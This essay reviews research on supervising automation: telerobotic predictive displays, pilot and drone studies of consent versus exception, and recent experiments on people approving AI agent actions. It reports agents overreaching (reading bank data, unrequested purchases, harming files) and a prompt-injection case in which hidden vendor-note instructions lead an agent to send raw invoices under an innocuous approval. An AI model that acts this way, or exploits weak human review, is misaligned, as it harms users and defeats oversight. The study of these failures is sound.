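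The National Research Council's *Telerobotics* (1995) gives a more cautious figure of up to 50 percent, and only under ideal conditions. The model has to describe the arm's motion reasonably well, and the arm should have little contact with objects or disturbances outside the model. The operator needs to see the real and predicted movements in the same picture, and the action has to be slower than human movement and perception. Assembly work breaks the condition on contact when the parts are small enough for the arm to push around. If the hand knocks a peg sideways, the drawing of the hand is still correct, but the peg is no longer where the operator thinks it is.

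In *The phantom robot*, Bejczy, Kim and Venema (1990) of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) replaced the line drawing with a realistic image of an industrial arm. The operator moved this phantom against a still picture of the task, and the real arm followed after the delay. In a preliminary experiment with a simple tapping task, the phantom significantly improved performance when the arm was moving freely and the delay was long. The researchers thought operators would need two views or a stereoscopic display for general three-dimensional work.

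ROTEX, a German robot arm that flew on the space shuttle Columbia in 1993, used predictive graphics in orbit. *Telerobotics*, by Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, gives its round-trip delay as 6 to 7 seconds, too long for the operator to feel the forces on the arm. The robot assembled a truss and caught a free-floating object. The German Aerospace Center's *ROTEX (1988–1993)* gives equal credit for compensating for the delay to the predictive graphics, the sensors in the gripper and the robot's ability to react locally. The flight didn't compare operators with and without the display, so how much it contributed to the success is unknown. The catch was autonomous, with computers predicting the object's motion and carrying out the grasp.

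The clearest comparison comes from *Every Move You Make* (Cardinaels, Ramakers and colleagues, 2026), in which 24 novices drove a simulated rover across lunar terrain with a delay of 2.56 seconds. Each drove with the delayed video alone and with three additions to it. One showed when each keypress would take effect. Another drew the rover's predicted path on the ground. The third drew a boundary around that path to show the farthest that slipping wheels and rough terrain could push the rover off it.

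| Added to the delayed video | Mean time | Median number of long pauses | Drivers who ran out of time | Mental demand (0–20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 198.5 s | 5 | 2 of 24 | 13.2 |
| Timing of commands | 204.2 s | 8.5 | 4 of 24 | 12.1 |
| Predicted path | 138.3 s | 1 | 0 of 24 | 7.3 |
| Path with error margins | 184.8 s | 1 | 2 of 24 | 9.3 |

The predicted path cut the median time by 36 percent, from 209.9 to 135.2 seconds, and was the only addition that significantly improved speed. It helped even though the forecast assumed perfect traction and the rover's wheels slipped, so a useful forecast doesn't have to be exact. The error margins made the task feel easier without reliably making it faster. The terrain kept drivers from leaving the route, and Cardinaels and colleagues didn't measure accuracy separately, so the study can't show whether people who trust a forecast become careless.

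The timing display failed even though it told drivers exactly when a command would take effect. They still had to work out where the rover would end up, and one participant said the display was "not supportive of controlling the robot". Similarly, a progress bar, or a line announcing that a cleanup script will run next, tells an agent's user when something will happen, but not what her database will look like afterwards.

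### Planning ahead of the robot

With Noyes and Sheridan's display, the arm still copied the operator's movements at the operator's pace. *Tele-autonomous system and method employing time/position synchrony/desynchrony*, a patent from the late 1980s by Conway, Volz and Walker, describes controls that separate the arm's pace from the operator's.

The main control is the *time clutch*. While it is engaged, the simulated arm can move only as fast as the real one. When the operator disengages it, she can move the simulated arm ahead as quickly as her skill allows. The system stores the path as a series of positions and marks it on the screen with a trail, and the real arm follows as fast as it can. In one example, the arm has to touch five boxes in a row. The operator's planned path has almost reached the fifth box when the real arm is less than halfway from the second to the third.

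According to the National Research Council, an easy movement through open space may need no attention, so while it runs, the operator can use this lead to rehearse a difficult later movement in slow motion or several times. A *position clutch* lets her rehearse without adding anything to the plan. *Tele-autonomous systems*, an article on the two clutches, reports that they improved performance even without a signal delay.

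When the operator works ahead of the arm, commands build up in a queue, and something may go wrong before the arm carries them out. Conway and colleagues added a *time brake* to deal with this. It runs the plan backward and deletes commands the arm hasn't yet carried out, starting with the most recent. The operator can choose how fast it deletes them or clear the whole queue at once.

The brake erases queued motion from the end backward, which affects how much warning the operator needs. Suppose the queue holds 20 seconds of motion and she notices an obstacle 12 seconds along the path. If the brake erases two seconds of motion every second, it clears the last 8 seconds of motion in 4 seconds, well before the arm reaches the obstacle. If the obstacle is only 3 seconds along, the brake has to erase 17 seconds of motion, which takes 8.5 seconds, and the arm hits the obstacle first. She would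 have to clear the whole queue at once, and that command also takes time to reach the arm.

Deleting from the end is still a sensible rule, because later steps usually rely on earlier ones. Suppose an agent plans to back up a table, convert it and delete the original. Removing only the backup makes the plan more dangerous, while removing only the deletion makes it safer. But the user can edit only steps that are still in a queue. If the agent sends all three steps as one script, a time brake has no queued steps to remove once the script has started.

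### Four ways to preview an agent's work

A written plan is the easiest preview to produce. The agent's language model lists the planned steps, and the user approves or edits them. The list may be too vague to check ("tidy up unused accounts"), or the agent may depart from it when a step fails. The user can also correct only the mistakes that are visible in the text. She can cross out "delete old backups", but she can't tell from "delete the test database" that the agent has connected to the live one.

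In a *dry run*, a tool lists the changes it would make without making them. A file-copying program, for example, can list every file it would overwrite. The forecast comes from ordinary code reading the actual files, but it covers only that tool's own changes. If deleting a customer's record causes another system to email the customer, the email won't be on the list. Steps that depend on earlier results are also hard to forecast. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tool's state may become visible only after a call has succeeded. When an agent writes a script, it probably also writes the script's dry-run option, so one coding mistake can make both the script and its forecast wrong.

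A dry run that lists 10,000 deletions is too long for anyone to read, but the total alone may be enough to spot a mistake. A user who expected about 300 deletions can cancel the operation without reading the list.

A developer can also run the whole job in a copy of the system. This reveals knock-on effects that a list would miss, provided the copy includes the parts they affect. Copies tend to be smaller and older than the original, and they often leave out connections to banks or email services. A script that processes 500 test records in a second would need over three minutes for 100,000 live ones, and it might block every customer's order during that time.

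Space engineers can preview an agent's actions unusually well. In December 2025, JPL planned drives for the Perseverance rover with Claude, Anthropic's language model, and checked them in simulation. A simulator's rules for wheels and slopes don't depend on the language model that proposed the route, and the rocks don't move while engineers check the plan.

The remaining option is a learned model, which predicts the next screen or system state from examples of earlier ones. It could preview actions on a website that nobody can copy and that has no dry run. Its predictions are likely to be worst for actions that rarely appear in the examples, and serious mistakes often involve such actions. Errors also build up over a plan. A model that predicted each step correctly 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, would predict all ten steps of a plan correctly only about 60 percent of the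 time.

A program could use such forecasts to hold back suspicious actions for a person to review. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 actions are harmful, and the program flags 9 of them and 5 percent of the harmless ones. The user would get about 59 warnings, about 50 of them false. Users might accept that many false warnings when reviewing payments but find them very annoying when reviewing file edits.

Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, mention a method that prepares responses to several possible screens during idle time, then runs the one that matches the screen that appears. A person could in principle review these responses in advance, but would have more to read than with a single plan.

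### Where the forecast comes from

The display used geometry and the control signal to draw the arm, so if an operator meant to reach a block but pushed the joystick too far, the drawing overshot the block.

An agent's written plan is not an independent prediction, because the same model chooses the action and describes its effects. An error about the situation will usually appear in both, so the plan will look consistent and won't warn the supervisor.

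A dry run is more useful than the agent's plan when the agent has mistaken a live database for a test copy. The plan describes deleting a test copy, while the dry run lists the server's real name and perhaps two million customer records. The user can then catch the error, but still has to notice the discrepancy. Asking the agent to explain its plan in more detail may add little, since the explanation comes from the same source as the plan.

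The forecast for the arm was also incomplete, because the model covered the arm much better than its surroundings. In Park's 1991 planning system, which the National Research Council describes, the operator marked out a path in a graphic model of the site, and the program checked it for collisions. As a precaution, the program treated any area the camera couldn't see as a solid object until a better view showed otherwise.

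Software previews often do the reverse. If a dry run can't detect an effect, the preview omits it, and the user may conclude that there isn't one. A preview built on Park's principle would list the effects on the billing service as unknown and mark the step as needing consent.

Arm operators also found out quickly when a forecast was wrong, because the video caught up with the drawing every few seconds. Developers could build a similar check into a batch job. The program would apply the first 20 changes, compare the results with the dry run, and halt if they didn't match. The check would help only if those 20 changes are reversible and resemble the rest.

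The analogy is weakest on speed. The National Research Council's last condition was that the action be slower than human movement and perception, and an agent that makes five changes a second is far too fast to meet it. A preview helps the user only if the agent waits while she reads it.

### When the target moves

The environment keeps changing while the agent waits. Su and colleagues studied this problem in agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots and clicking. In one test, a color-matching game, the agent chose a cyan swatch but took 5.8 seconds to produce the click. The swatches rotated during that time, so the click would have landed on orange.

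Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use failure. The agent checks a condition, but the condition stops being true before the agent acts on it. Chen and colleagues note that even a short delay can cause this failure when an agent clicks. They also warn that a single shell command or call to another program has greater consequences than a click, so acting on outdated information could do more harm there.

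In the color game, a second, much smaller model monitored the screen. Just before the agent's click was sent, this model estimated a 97 percent chance that the target was no longer valid. The surrounding program discarded the click, the agent checked the screen again, and its next click solved the task.

This system, NightWatch, can also interrupt the agent's reasoning when something important changes on the screen, and wake the agent as soon as a page has settled. On 100 desktop tasks, it reduced the share of steps with an out-of-date action from 17.4 to 8.3 percent, but the success rate hardly changed, at 68.0 percent compared with 66.3 without it. On 49 web tasks where the page kept changing, success rose from 39.5 to 44.2 percent, a modest gain given that results varied by four or five points between runs. The check before each action had a clearer effect. When Su and colleagues removed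 it, the share of targeted actions sent after their target had changed rose from 3.6 to 15.9 percent.

Su and colleagues also tested a cruder check, which compared the pixels around the target just before each click. On the changing web pages, the agent succeeded 33.3 percent of the time with this check, less often than with no check at all, because the check couldn't distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that made the click wrong.

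Waiting for human approval lengthens the time between an agent's observation and its action. If an agent takes 5.8 seconds to prepare an action and its user spends 20 seconds reading the preview, the action is based on information that is nearly 26 seconds old. The delay grows if the user reads carefully or steps away. Giving users more time to object therefore makes the preview more likely to be out of date when the agent acts.

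One remedy is to attach conditions to the approval. For example, the user approves a refund on the condition that the order is still unrefunded, and the program checks this at the moment it pays. The stopping conditions in Mantran commands worked in a similar way. A payment system can make the check and the payment a single step, so nothing can change in between. An agent working through a screen can't combine the two steps. NightWatch's check takes about a quarter of a second, and the target could still move during that time. On pages that change faster than the agent can reason, every action is out of date before the agent sends it, and checking again only leads it to discard one click after another.

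A fresh check also cannot establish whether the agent chose the right action. In the color game, the watcher could detect that the cyan swatch had moved, but not whether cyan was the right color to pick. On 11 of the desktop tasks, the agent failed every time with or without NightWatch, mostly because it ended the task itself with a wrong result.

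## Cockpit and drone-control experiments on consent and exception

An airliner or a drone keeps flying while its supervisor thinks, unlike the blocks in Black's laboratory, which stayed put while an operator waited for the picture. Pilots and drone operators are therefore closer to the position of someone supervising a software agent. By the late 1990s, researchers were testing how well management by consent worked for pilots, and studies comparing it with management by exception in drone control soon followed.

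### Clearances that pilots approved

In Olson and Sarter's survey, *Automation management strategies* (2000), airline pilots said they preferred management by consent mainly because it kept them in control. Many also said that automation was too easy to override, too hard to override, or both.

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested how well consent worked in practice by having 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents. During each descent, air traffic control sent clearances, which are instructions on matters such as route and altitude. Some pilots had a system that loaded the clearances into the plane's computers automatically. Olson and Sarter also varied the time pressure and whether the display used text or graphics.

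Every descent contained a conflict that the pilot should have caught. Olson and Sarter (1999) distinguish two kinds in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*. In a *goal conflict*, the clearance is wrong. It may break another restriction on the flight or be impossible to follow, like an instruction to descend to an altitude above the plane's current one. In an *implementation conflict*, the automation carries out the clearance in a way the pilot doesn't expect or want.

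Pilots often missed the conflicts and let the automation go ahead. They were particularly bad at catching implementation conflicts, most of all when the automation did more than they expected. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) gives an example from the 757. When a pilot selects a different runway, the flight computer deletes the altitude restrictions for the descent, because a new runway often means landing from the opposite direction. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, controllers still expect the plane to meet those restrictions. Pilots tend to check that the change they asked for has happened, so they often overlook the deletion.

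An agent's user can make the same mistake. If she approves an update to a payment library, she will probably check that the new version works but has no particular reason to check whether the agent also changed the refund settings.

Nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page they needed to detect one error still missed it, which Olson blames on a cluttered layout with many similar-looking numbers. A second pilot may not add much protection. Olson cites research in which the second crew member caught relatively few errors because both people had a similar picture of the situation.

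Time pressure made detection significantly worse. In the survey, pilots had said they would move toward management by exception when they were short of time. If they miss more conflicts under time pressure anyway, they may give up less protection by switching than it seems. But the simulator study didn't include management by exception, so it can't show which style would have caught more errors.

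Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on the aircraft were the least likely to notice the automation's mistakes, less likely even than pilots with fewer hours, possibly because they had forgotten parts of their initial training and hadn't yet made up for it with experience. Olson's 1999 dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, also links missed conflicts to high trust in air traffic control and, more surprisingly, to low trust in the automation, which might have been expected to make pilots check more carefully.

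The study probably makes consent look more effective than it is in ordinary flying, where nearly every clearance is fine. A pilot who has met a conflict on each of the first four descents has good reason to look for one on the fifth.

### Approving proposals from several drones

*Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, 2002) compared manual control, consent and exception for one person supervising up to four simulated drones. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reports that consent scored best on performance, trust and situation awareness (how well a person knows what is going on). When the system became less reliable, people trusted it less as the number of drones grew, but more when they took an active part in planning and carrying out decisions.

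It is less clear whether the result held up, because accounts of a 2004 follow-up by Ruff and others differ. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, say it found no difference between the styles, while Cummings, Bruni and colleagues count it as evidence for management by consent.

Consent worked less well in a study by Dunlap (2006), which Cummings, Bruni and colleagues also describe. Groups of four, six or eight combat drones proposed plans, and the operator could accept a plan, reject it or submit another. Because the proposals were usually right, operators got used to accepting them. With more automation, the drones destroyed more things that weren't targets. This looks like *approval fatigue*, the decline in attention that comes with approving many similar requests. The final design limited each operator to four drones.

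Consent can fail in two ways when requests come quickly. The pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiment had too little time to find what was wrong, while the operators in Dunlap's had stopped checking. A permission prompt that waits indefinitely gives people more time to find problems but doesn't break a habit of not checking.

Management by exception is supposed to let one person supervise more machines. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues surveyed studies of this and found that operators handled four or five vehicles under management by consent, and eight to twelve only once designers introduced management by exception or more automation. The reviewers assigned the automation levels themselves after the fact, and most of the studies relied on expert observers to judge whether performance was acceptable.

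The highest figure in their table, 12, also complicates the comparison. It comes from a study of Tomahawk missiles in which automation handled all the flying and navigation. The operator had only the mission decisions left to make, and the table classes these as management by consent. Consent may therefore work for a dozen machines if the operator has to approve only a few high-level decisions. Approving the goals of 12 software agents takes far less reading than approving every file edit by one.

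### Thirty seconds to veto

The experiment that produced Cummings and Mitchell's waiting times also compared the 30-second veto with three other versions of the software. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) describe it in full in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*. Each of the 12 operators, recruited for their drone, military or pilot experience, supervised four drones in two 30-minute sessions. Both sessions began with 19 targets, but one had 7 unexpected events and the other had 13.

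Each version had three users:

- **Table:** the schedule appeared as text.
- **Timeline:** the schedule appeared as colored bars.
- **Timeline with advice:** the computer also highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested delaying particular targets.
- **Exception:** up to 30 seconds before the computer armed or fired a weapon, a box showed the target, the action and a countdown, and the operator could veto it.

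Headquarters occasionally removed a target from the list and announced this in a red chat message with a sound. The operator then had to ensure that no drone fired on that target. Under management by exception, she had to connect the chat message with a countdown box that showed nothing unusual. Each operator had roughly two chances to let a drone fire on a removed target in the quieter session and three in the busier one.

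Across all four versions, operators destroyed one wrong target in the quieter session and seven in the busier one. The groups using management by exception and the plain table made more of these errors than the other two groups, but the differences between versions were far from statistically significant (p = 0.878).

Cummings and Mitchell nevertheless see signs that people managing by exception had *automation bias*, meaning that they accepted the computer's decisions without looking for evidence against them. Eight errors are too few to support this, and the explanation doesn't fit the people with the plain table, who fired every weapon themselves and had no automatic decision to accept.

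In the busier session, overall performance was significantly higher under management by exception than under the timeline with advice, but not significantly higher than under the other two versions. Cummings and Mitchell treat the timeline with advice as their closest equivalent to management by consent, so they contrast this result with the success of consent in Ruff's study.

That version did badly because the highlighted busy periods led operators to try to perfect the whole schedule, and they kept requesting delays while the drones needed attention. This problem had little to do with consent. For firing, all three versions without the veto worked much like consent, since a drone reported that it was ready and waited for the operator's command. The two studies therefore disagree less than they seem to.

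### Does exception free attention?

To test whether management by exception frees attention, the researchers sent participants questions through the chat window and timed the replies. People using management by exception answered about as slowly as those with the plain table, and more slowly than the other two groups. Their ratings of their own workload didn't differ significantly from the other groups' ratings.

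Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the exception group had to work harder to keep track of events because they weren't carrying out the actions themselves. Cummings and Mitchell, writing about the same three people, call them complacent. Both explanations could be right if the operators watched the drones closely but didn't compare the countdown boxes with the updated target list.

Observers also gave the exception group the highest marks for understanding the current situation, but half of that mark depended on how long drones waited at targets because the operator had lost track of them. In this group the computer fired without an order, so a drone couldn't be left waiting because the operator had forgotten to give one. The group could therefore have earned higher marks without understanding the situation any better than the others.

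Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, report a later Air Force experiment in which people planning drone routes took longer when automation was high. They spent the extra time checking the computer's imperfect suggestions rather than complacently accepting them.

Management by exception removes the work of giving each command, but the supervisor then has to put some of that effort into checking. If she doesn't check, she may lose track of what is happening, and her veto is of little use when she needs it. Together, these studies give little support to the idea that management by exception simply frees attention.

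### Getting back into the loop

A supervisor who has lost track has to understand the situation again before she can take over. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, studied this by letting the automation fail. Thirty people worked on a simulated control task with different parts of it automated. Automation that carried out the actions helped them most while it worked. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well.

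This is awkward for both styles of supervision, because the machine carries out the action in either case. A developer who has approved 40 database commands has made 40 decisions but typed none of the commands, and she may be slow to repair the database by hand. Automating the choice between options had a milder effect. It lowered workload and raised situation awareness but improved performance only slightly.

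The long waits in the drone experiment were mostly time people took to notice a problem, not to recover from it. One overloaded operator tried to keep all four drones going and left one circling a target for nearly five minutes before he realized it had stopped following the plan. He missed six targets, while another, who concentrated on two drones at a time, missed three.

In Olson and Sarter's simulator, pilots whose clearances loaded automatically knew less about the plane's current state and were less likely to catch an instruction to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the plane then climbed, they could see that something was wrong, but some responded late and others lost time trying to fix an autopilot that they wrongly assumed was faulty.

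Even after diagnosing a problem correctly, a supervisor may find it easier to stop the automation than to redirect it. In Olson and Sarter's survey, more than 75 percent of the reported problems with overriding automation involved reprogramming it, not taking manual control. A user may likewise stop an agent's half-finished migration with one click and then spend an hour working out how to get the agent to finish it safely.

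Designers can shorten some of this recovery. Ruff and Calhoun tested a display for operators switching from one drone's camera to another's. The automatic version pulled back from the old scene for half a second, showed the whole area for two seconds, and zoomed in on the new scene for five. Operators made better decisions about where to point the new camera than they did with an instant switch, even though they got its picture 7.5 seconds later. The results also supported letting the operator control the middle stage, when the whole area was in view.

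A short summary of the task and its latest changes might serve the same purpose for someone switching between agents, but a veto window of a few seconds would close before she finished reading it.

### Mixed settings

Ruff and Calhoun's experiments suggest that mixing consent and exception in one product, as Todoist does, slows users down. Their operators first assigned new tasks to drones and then changed the drones' routes. They finished both jobs faster when the two had similar levels of automation than when one was highly automated and the other wasn't.

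A follow-up with a heavier workload had similar results. Ruff and Calhoun attributed the difference to *mode errors*, in which a person acts on a false belief about how the automation is set. For example, a user whose agent asks before deleting files may assume that it also asks before overwriting them. The experiments suggest keeping the rule for when an agent asks simple enough for a user to remember. They don't show that designers should use one style for everything, because they compared low and high automation, which isn't quite the same as consent and exception.

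### Fewer actions and longer windows

The people in these studies were better prepared than most users of agents. The pilots flew 757s professionally. The drone operators trained for 90 to 120 minutes and had to reach a minimum score before the test, and two of the 12 needed an extra practice session to reach it. A lack of training is therefore unlikely to explain their poor results.

They also had more time than someone supervising a fast software agent would. With 19 targets, and with arming and firing as separate actions, an operator under management by exception would see about 38 countdown boxes in half an hour, or one every 47 seconds. An agent making five changes a second would produce 38 in less than 8 seconds. The designers also chose the 30-second countdown. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues report that Patriot missile crews had about 15 seconds to veto, while *Automation and Accountability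 in Decision Support System Interface Design* puts the figure at ten.

The designers could add a countdown because they knew in advance that arming and firing were the dangerous actions. A software agent's most harmful step may be an ordinary command run in the wrong place, so a designer needs a way to recognize that step before putting a countdown on it.

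## Experiments on people approving agent actions

Permission prompts avoid the need to identify the dangerous step in advance. The agent asks for approval of nearly every action, and the user is supposed to recognize the dangerous one. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups tested how well people do this.

### One dangerous command in a session

The largest test comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that an automatic check would replace most permission prompts in the company's coding agent. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran,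 even if the tester approved it.

Of the 1,053 commands, the testers blocked 143 (13.6%) and the automatic check blocked 937 (89%). Both blocked 137 of them, only the check blocked 800, only the tester blocked 6, and neither blocked the remaining 110.

Testers blocked 5% of the 116 commands that got past the check, compared with 15% of the ones the check also blocked. Using both together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone, which should worry anyone who expects a person to catch what the software misses. But the testers weren't reviewing only the commands that got past the check, so the study can't show how carefully people would review a shorter list of prompts.

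Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. The drop could be approval fatigue, or the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

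The testers had no stake in the code and worked in an environment built for the study, where commands could do no harm. Testers who assumed this may have been less careful, which could explain much of the low figure. But people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual. Anthropic doesn't report the testers' expertise or how long they took to decide.

The company was also comparing people with its own product, in the announcement that made it the default. The company doesn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked during the study, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but points out that the check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

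### Too little time or too little attention

The prompt stayed on the screen until the testers answered it, so a short veto window can't explain why they did so badly. The signal always appeared and the response was always in time, so the chance of a successful veto was the chance that a tester noticed the danger, about 0.14.

If the same people had faced a countdown, and half of those who noticed the danger had objected before it ran out, they would have stopped about 7% of the commands. A longer countdown, with no other change, would have let them stop at most 14%. For people who had already answered 50 prompts, the limit would have been about 5%.

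The testers may still have felt hurried. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, and found that time pressure helped determine how closely practitioners examined an agent's work. That pressure comes from the job, so a prompt that waits longer doesn't relieve it.

Forcing people to slow down doesn't seem to help much either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets in images. Making people respond more slowly didn't increase the number they found. Only mixing in bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. In *AI Watchdog (2026)*, a study of manipulative conversations with AI, a well-timed warning changed what people did, but the same warning with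 an added deliberation step had no detectable benefit over no warning.

### Prompts that leave out the danger

The testers could have seen the danger by reading the command, but other requests look harmless even when read carefully. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the approval prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

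Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests like this, half of them unsafe. Each person saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
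| The same facts, organized around what the action would do | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Organizing the facts may have reduced unsafe approvals further, by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Both fuller prompts also failed on 7 of 30 requests where the danger depended on a chain of steps.

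The decision times partly weaken the case against longer windows. People with the fuller prompts took at least twice as long as those with the short description. With a 30-second countdown like the one in the drone experiment, at least half of their decisions would have come too late. A longer window is worth having if the prompt contains useful information and the person is willing to read it.

The volunteers had good reason to be willing, because half of the requests they saw were unsafe. Ordinary users see far fewer unsafe requests, and Hossain and colleagues expect habit to be the main risk when violations are rare.

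Some users respond to frequent approval prompts by turning them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files (2026)* examines 290 reports of agents harming files and counts the user's review as a contributing cause in 105. In 80 of the 105, the user had set the agent to run everything without asking, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

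This makes past approvals a poor guide to what a user wants. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. A program that learned from a tired user's clicks to stop asking about deletions would treat approvals she gave out of fatigue as lasting permission to delete.

### Rules that users write in advance

If people pay little attention to the fortieth prompt, it seems sensible to have them decide once, while they are fresh, what an agent may do. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, run in August 2026 after publicly registering the hypotheses and analysis plan. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions, including booking a ride to the airport and tidying an inbox. Eleven actions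 were necessary for the user's tasks. The other seven overreached, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass.

One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, an AI model let some actions through and passed the rest to the user, including all seven that overreached. People in the third group first wrote a rule for each of four categories of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Each rule let the assistant act automatically, required it to ask first, or forbade the action.

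| Group | People | Overreaching actions blocked | Prompts per person | Total time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142.1 s |
| Model reviews first | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120.0 s |
| User's own rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 128.8 s |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved every action and 14.5 points less than those with the model. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The assistant completed nearly all the necessary actions in every group. Writing rules reduced the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time once setup was included.

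The rules had little effect because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask first" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "automatically" for 10. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, 133 did so because the user approved them at the prompt.

The reason these users approved so much is less clear. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group asked to review every action. Selection explains part of this gap, since anyone who had forbidden reading private data never saw a prompt about it. But selection can't explain their lower overall blocking rate, which already counts those automatic refusals. Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already dealt with the risk, though the experiment didn't test this.

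Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. One of the seven overreaching actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and 30 of the 34 people in the first group allowed it. Excluding the call, the approval rates are 32% and 61%, so the gap remains. Users with an "ask first" rule also approved actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take, in 24 of the 56 cases where they saw one.

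Yan first assigned people to groups at random, then put all the later recruits in the rules group to even out the numbers. The later recruits didn't create the gap between the rules group and those who approved every action, because it was 25 points among the 94 people from the first round. But only 16 of those 94 had written rules.

As in Anthropic's study, the prompts had no deadline. People who approved every action spent about 8 seconds on each. All three groups reported feeling highly in control, so feeling in control is a poor measure of how well a user is protected.

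Yan suggests a short countdown before reversible actions so that the user can cancel them, and an option to undo them afterwards. The experiment didn't include a countdown.

### Watching an agent on manipulative pages

Supervisors don't always get a prompt. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, a September 2025 study by Tang, Chen and colleagues, had 22 people watch an agent and stop it if they objected. The agent visited web pages containing *dark patterns*, designs that steer visitors into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing their data.

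The experiment had 16 pages, each with a different manipulation. Every participant did eight tasks alone and supervised eight others by watching recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. Participants could pause a recording or skip the rest of it. Skipping counted as an objection and letting it play counted as approval, so the arrangement was close to management by exception.

On average across the 16 pages, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising the agent. They did better with the agent on ten pages, equally well on four and worse on two. The gain was largest for preselected settings, where avoidance rose from 33% to 80%. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person's choice could shift a task's result in either condition by about 9 points.

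The supervisors succeeded largely because they were cautious. They often stopped the agent at the first surprise, such as when it accepted terms and conditions without scrolling through them, and so avoided manipulations they hadn't identified. Stopping at any surprise shortens response time because the supervisor doesn't need to understand it first, but it also means abandoning some tasks that were going well.

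The supervisors' success was partly due to the agent. When Tang and colleagues ran Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. People supervising it avoided the manipulation at least 91% of the time on those 11 pages, but 82%, 80%, 50%, 33% and 25% of the time on the other five. Supervisors therefore did worst on the pages where the agent was most likely to leave the decision to them.

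Supervision also narrowed people's attention. They reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of those they did alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected, and one "did not even see other ones". Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions, often missing actions because the screen changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made its choices. Participants also felt less in control.

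All of this happened with a recording, which the supervisor could pause without consequence. A live agent might have finished several more steps before she found the button.

### Expert reviewers and rare dangers

In all of these experiments, the action waited for the person or the person could pause the recording. They are therefore good tests of whether people notice a problem, but none measured how often an attentive person would have been too late to stop the action. To measure that, researchers would have to give people a clear warning and vary only the length of the countdown.

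The reviewers also had little to lose, since none of them was responsible for the system the agent was changing. Most had no particular expertise in it either. The most important untested case is an engineer who runs a company's production database and is asked to approve a dangerous action only once every few months. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That may be good advice, but its study of 1,053 testers doesn't support or refute it.

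An expert may well do better, because she knows what the command would do and will have to deal with the consequences. The practitioners in Salerno's study said they looked more closely when a task was important or an action could do serious damage.

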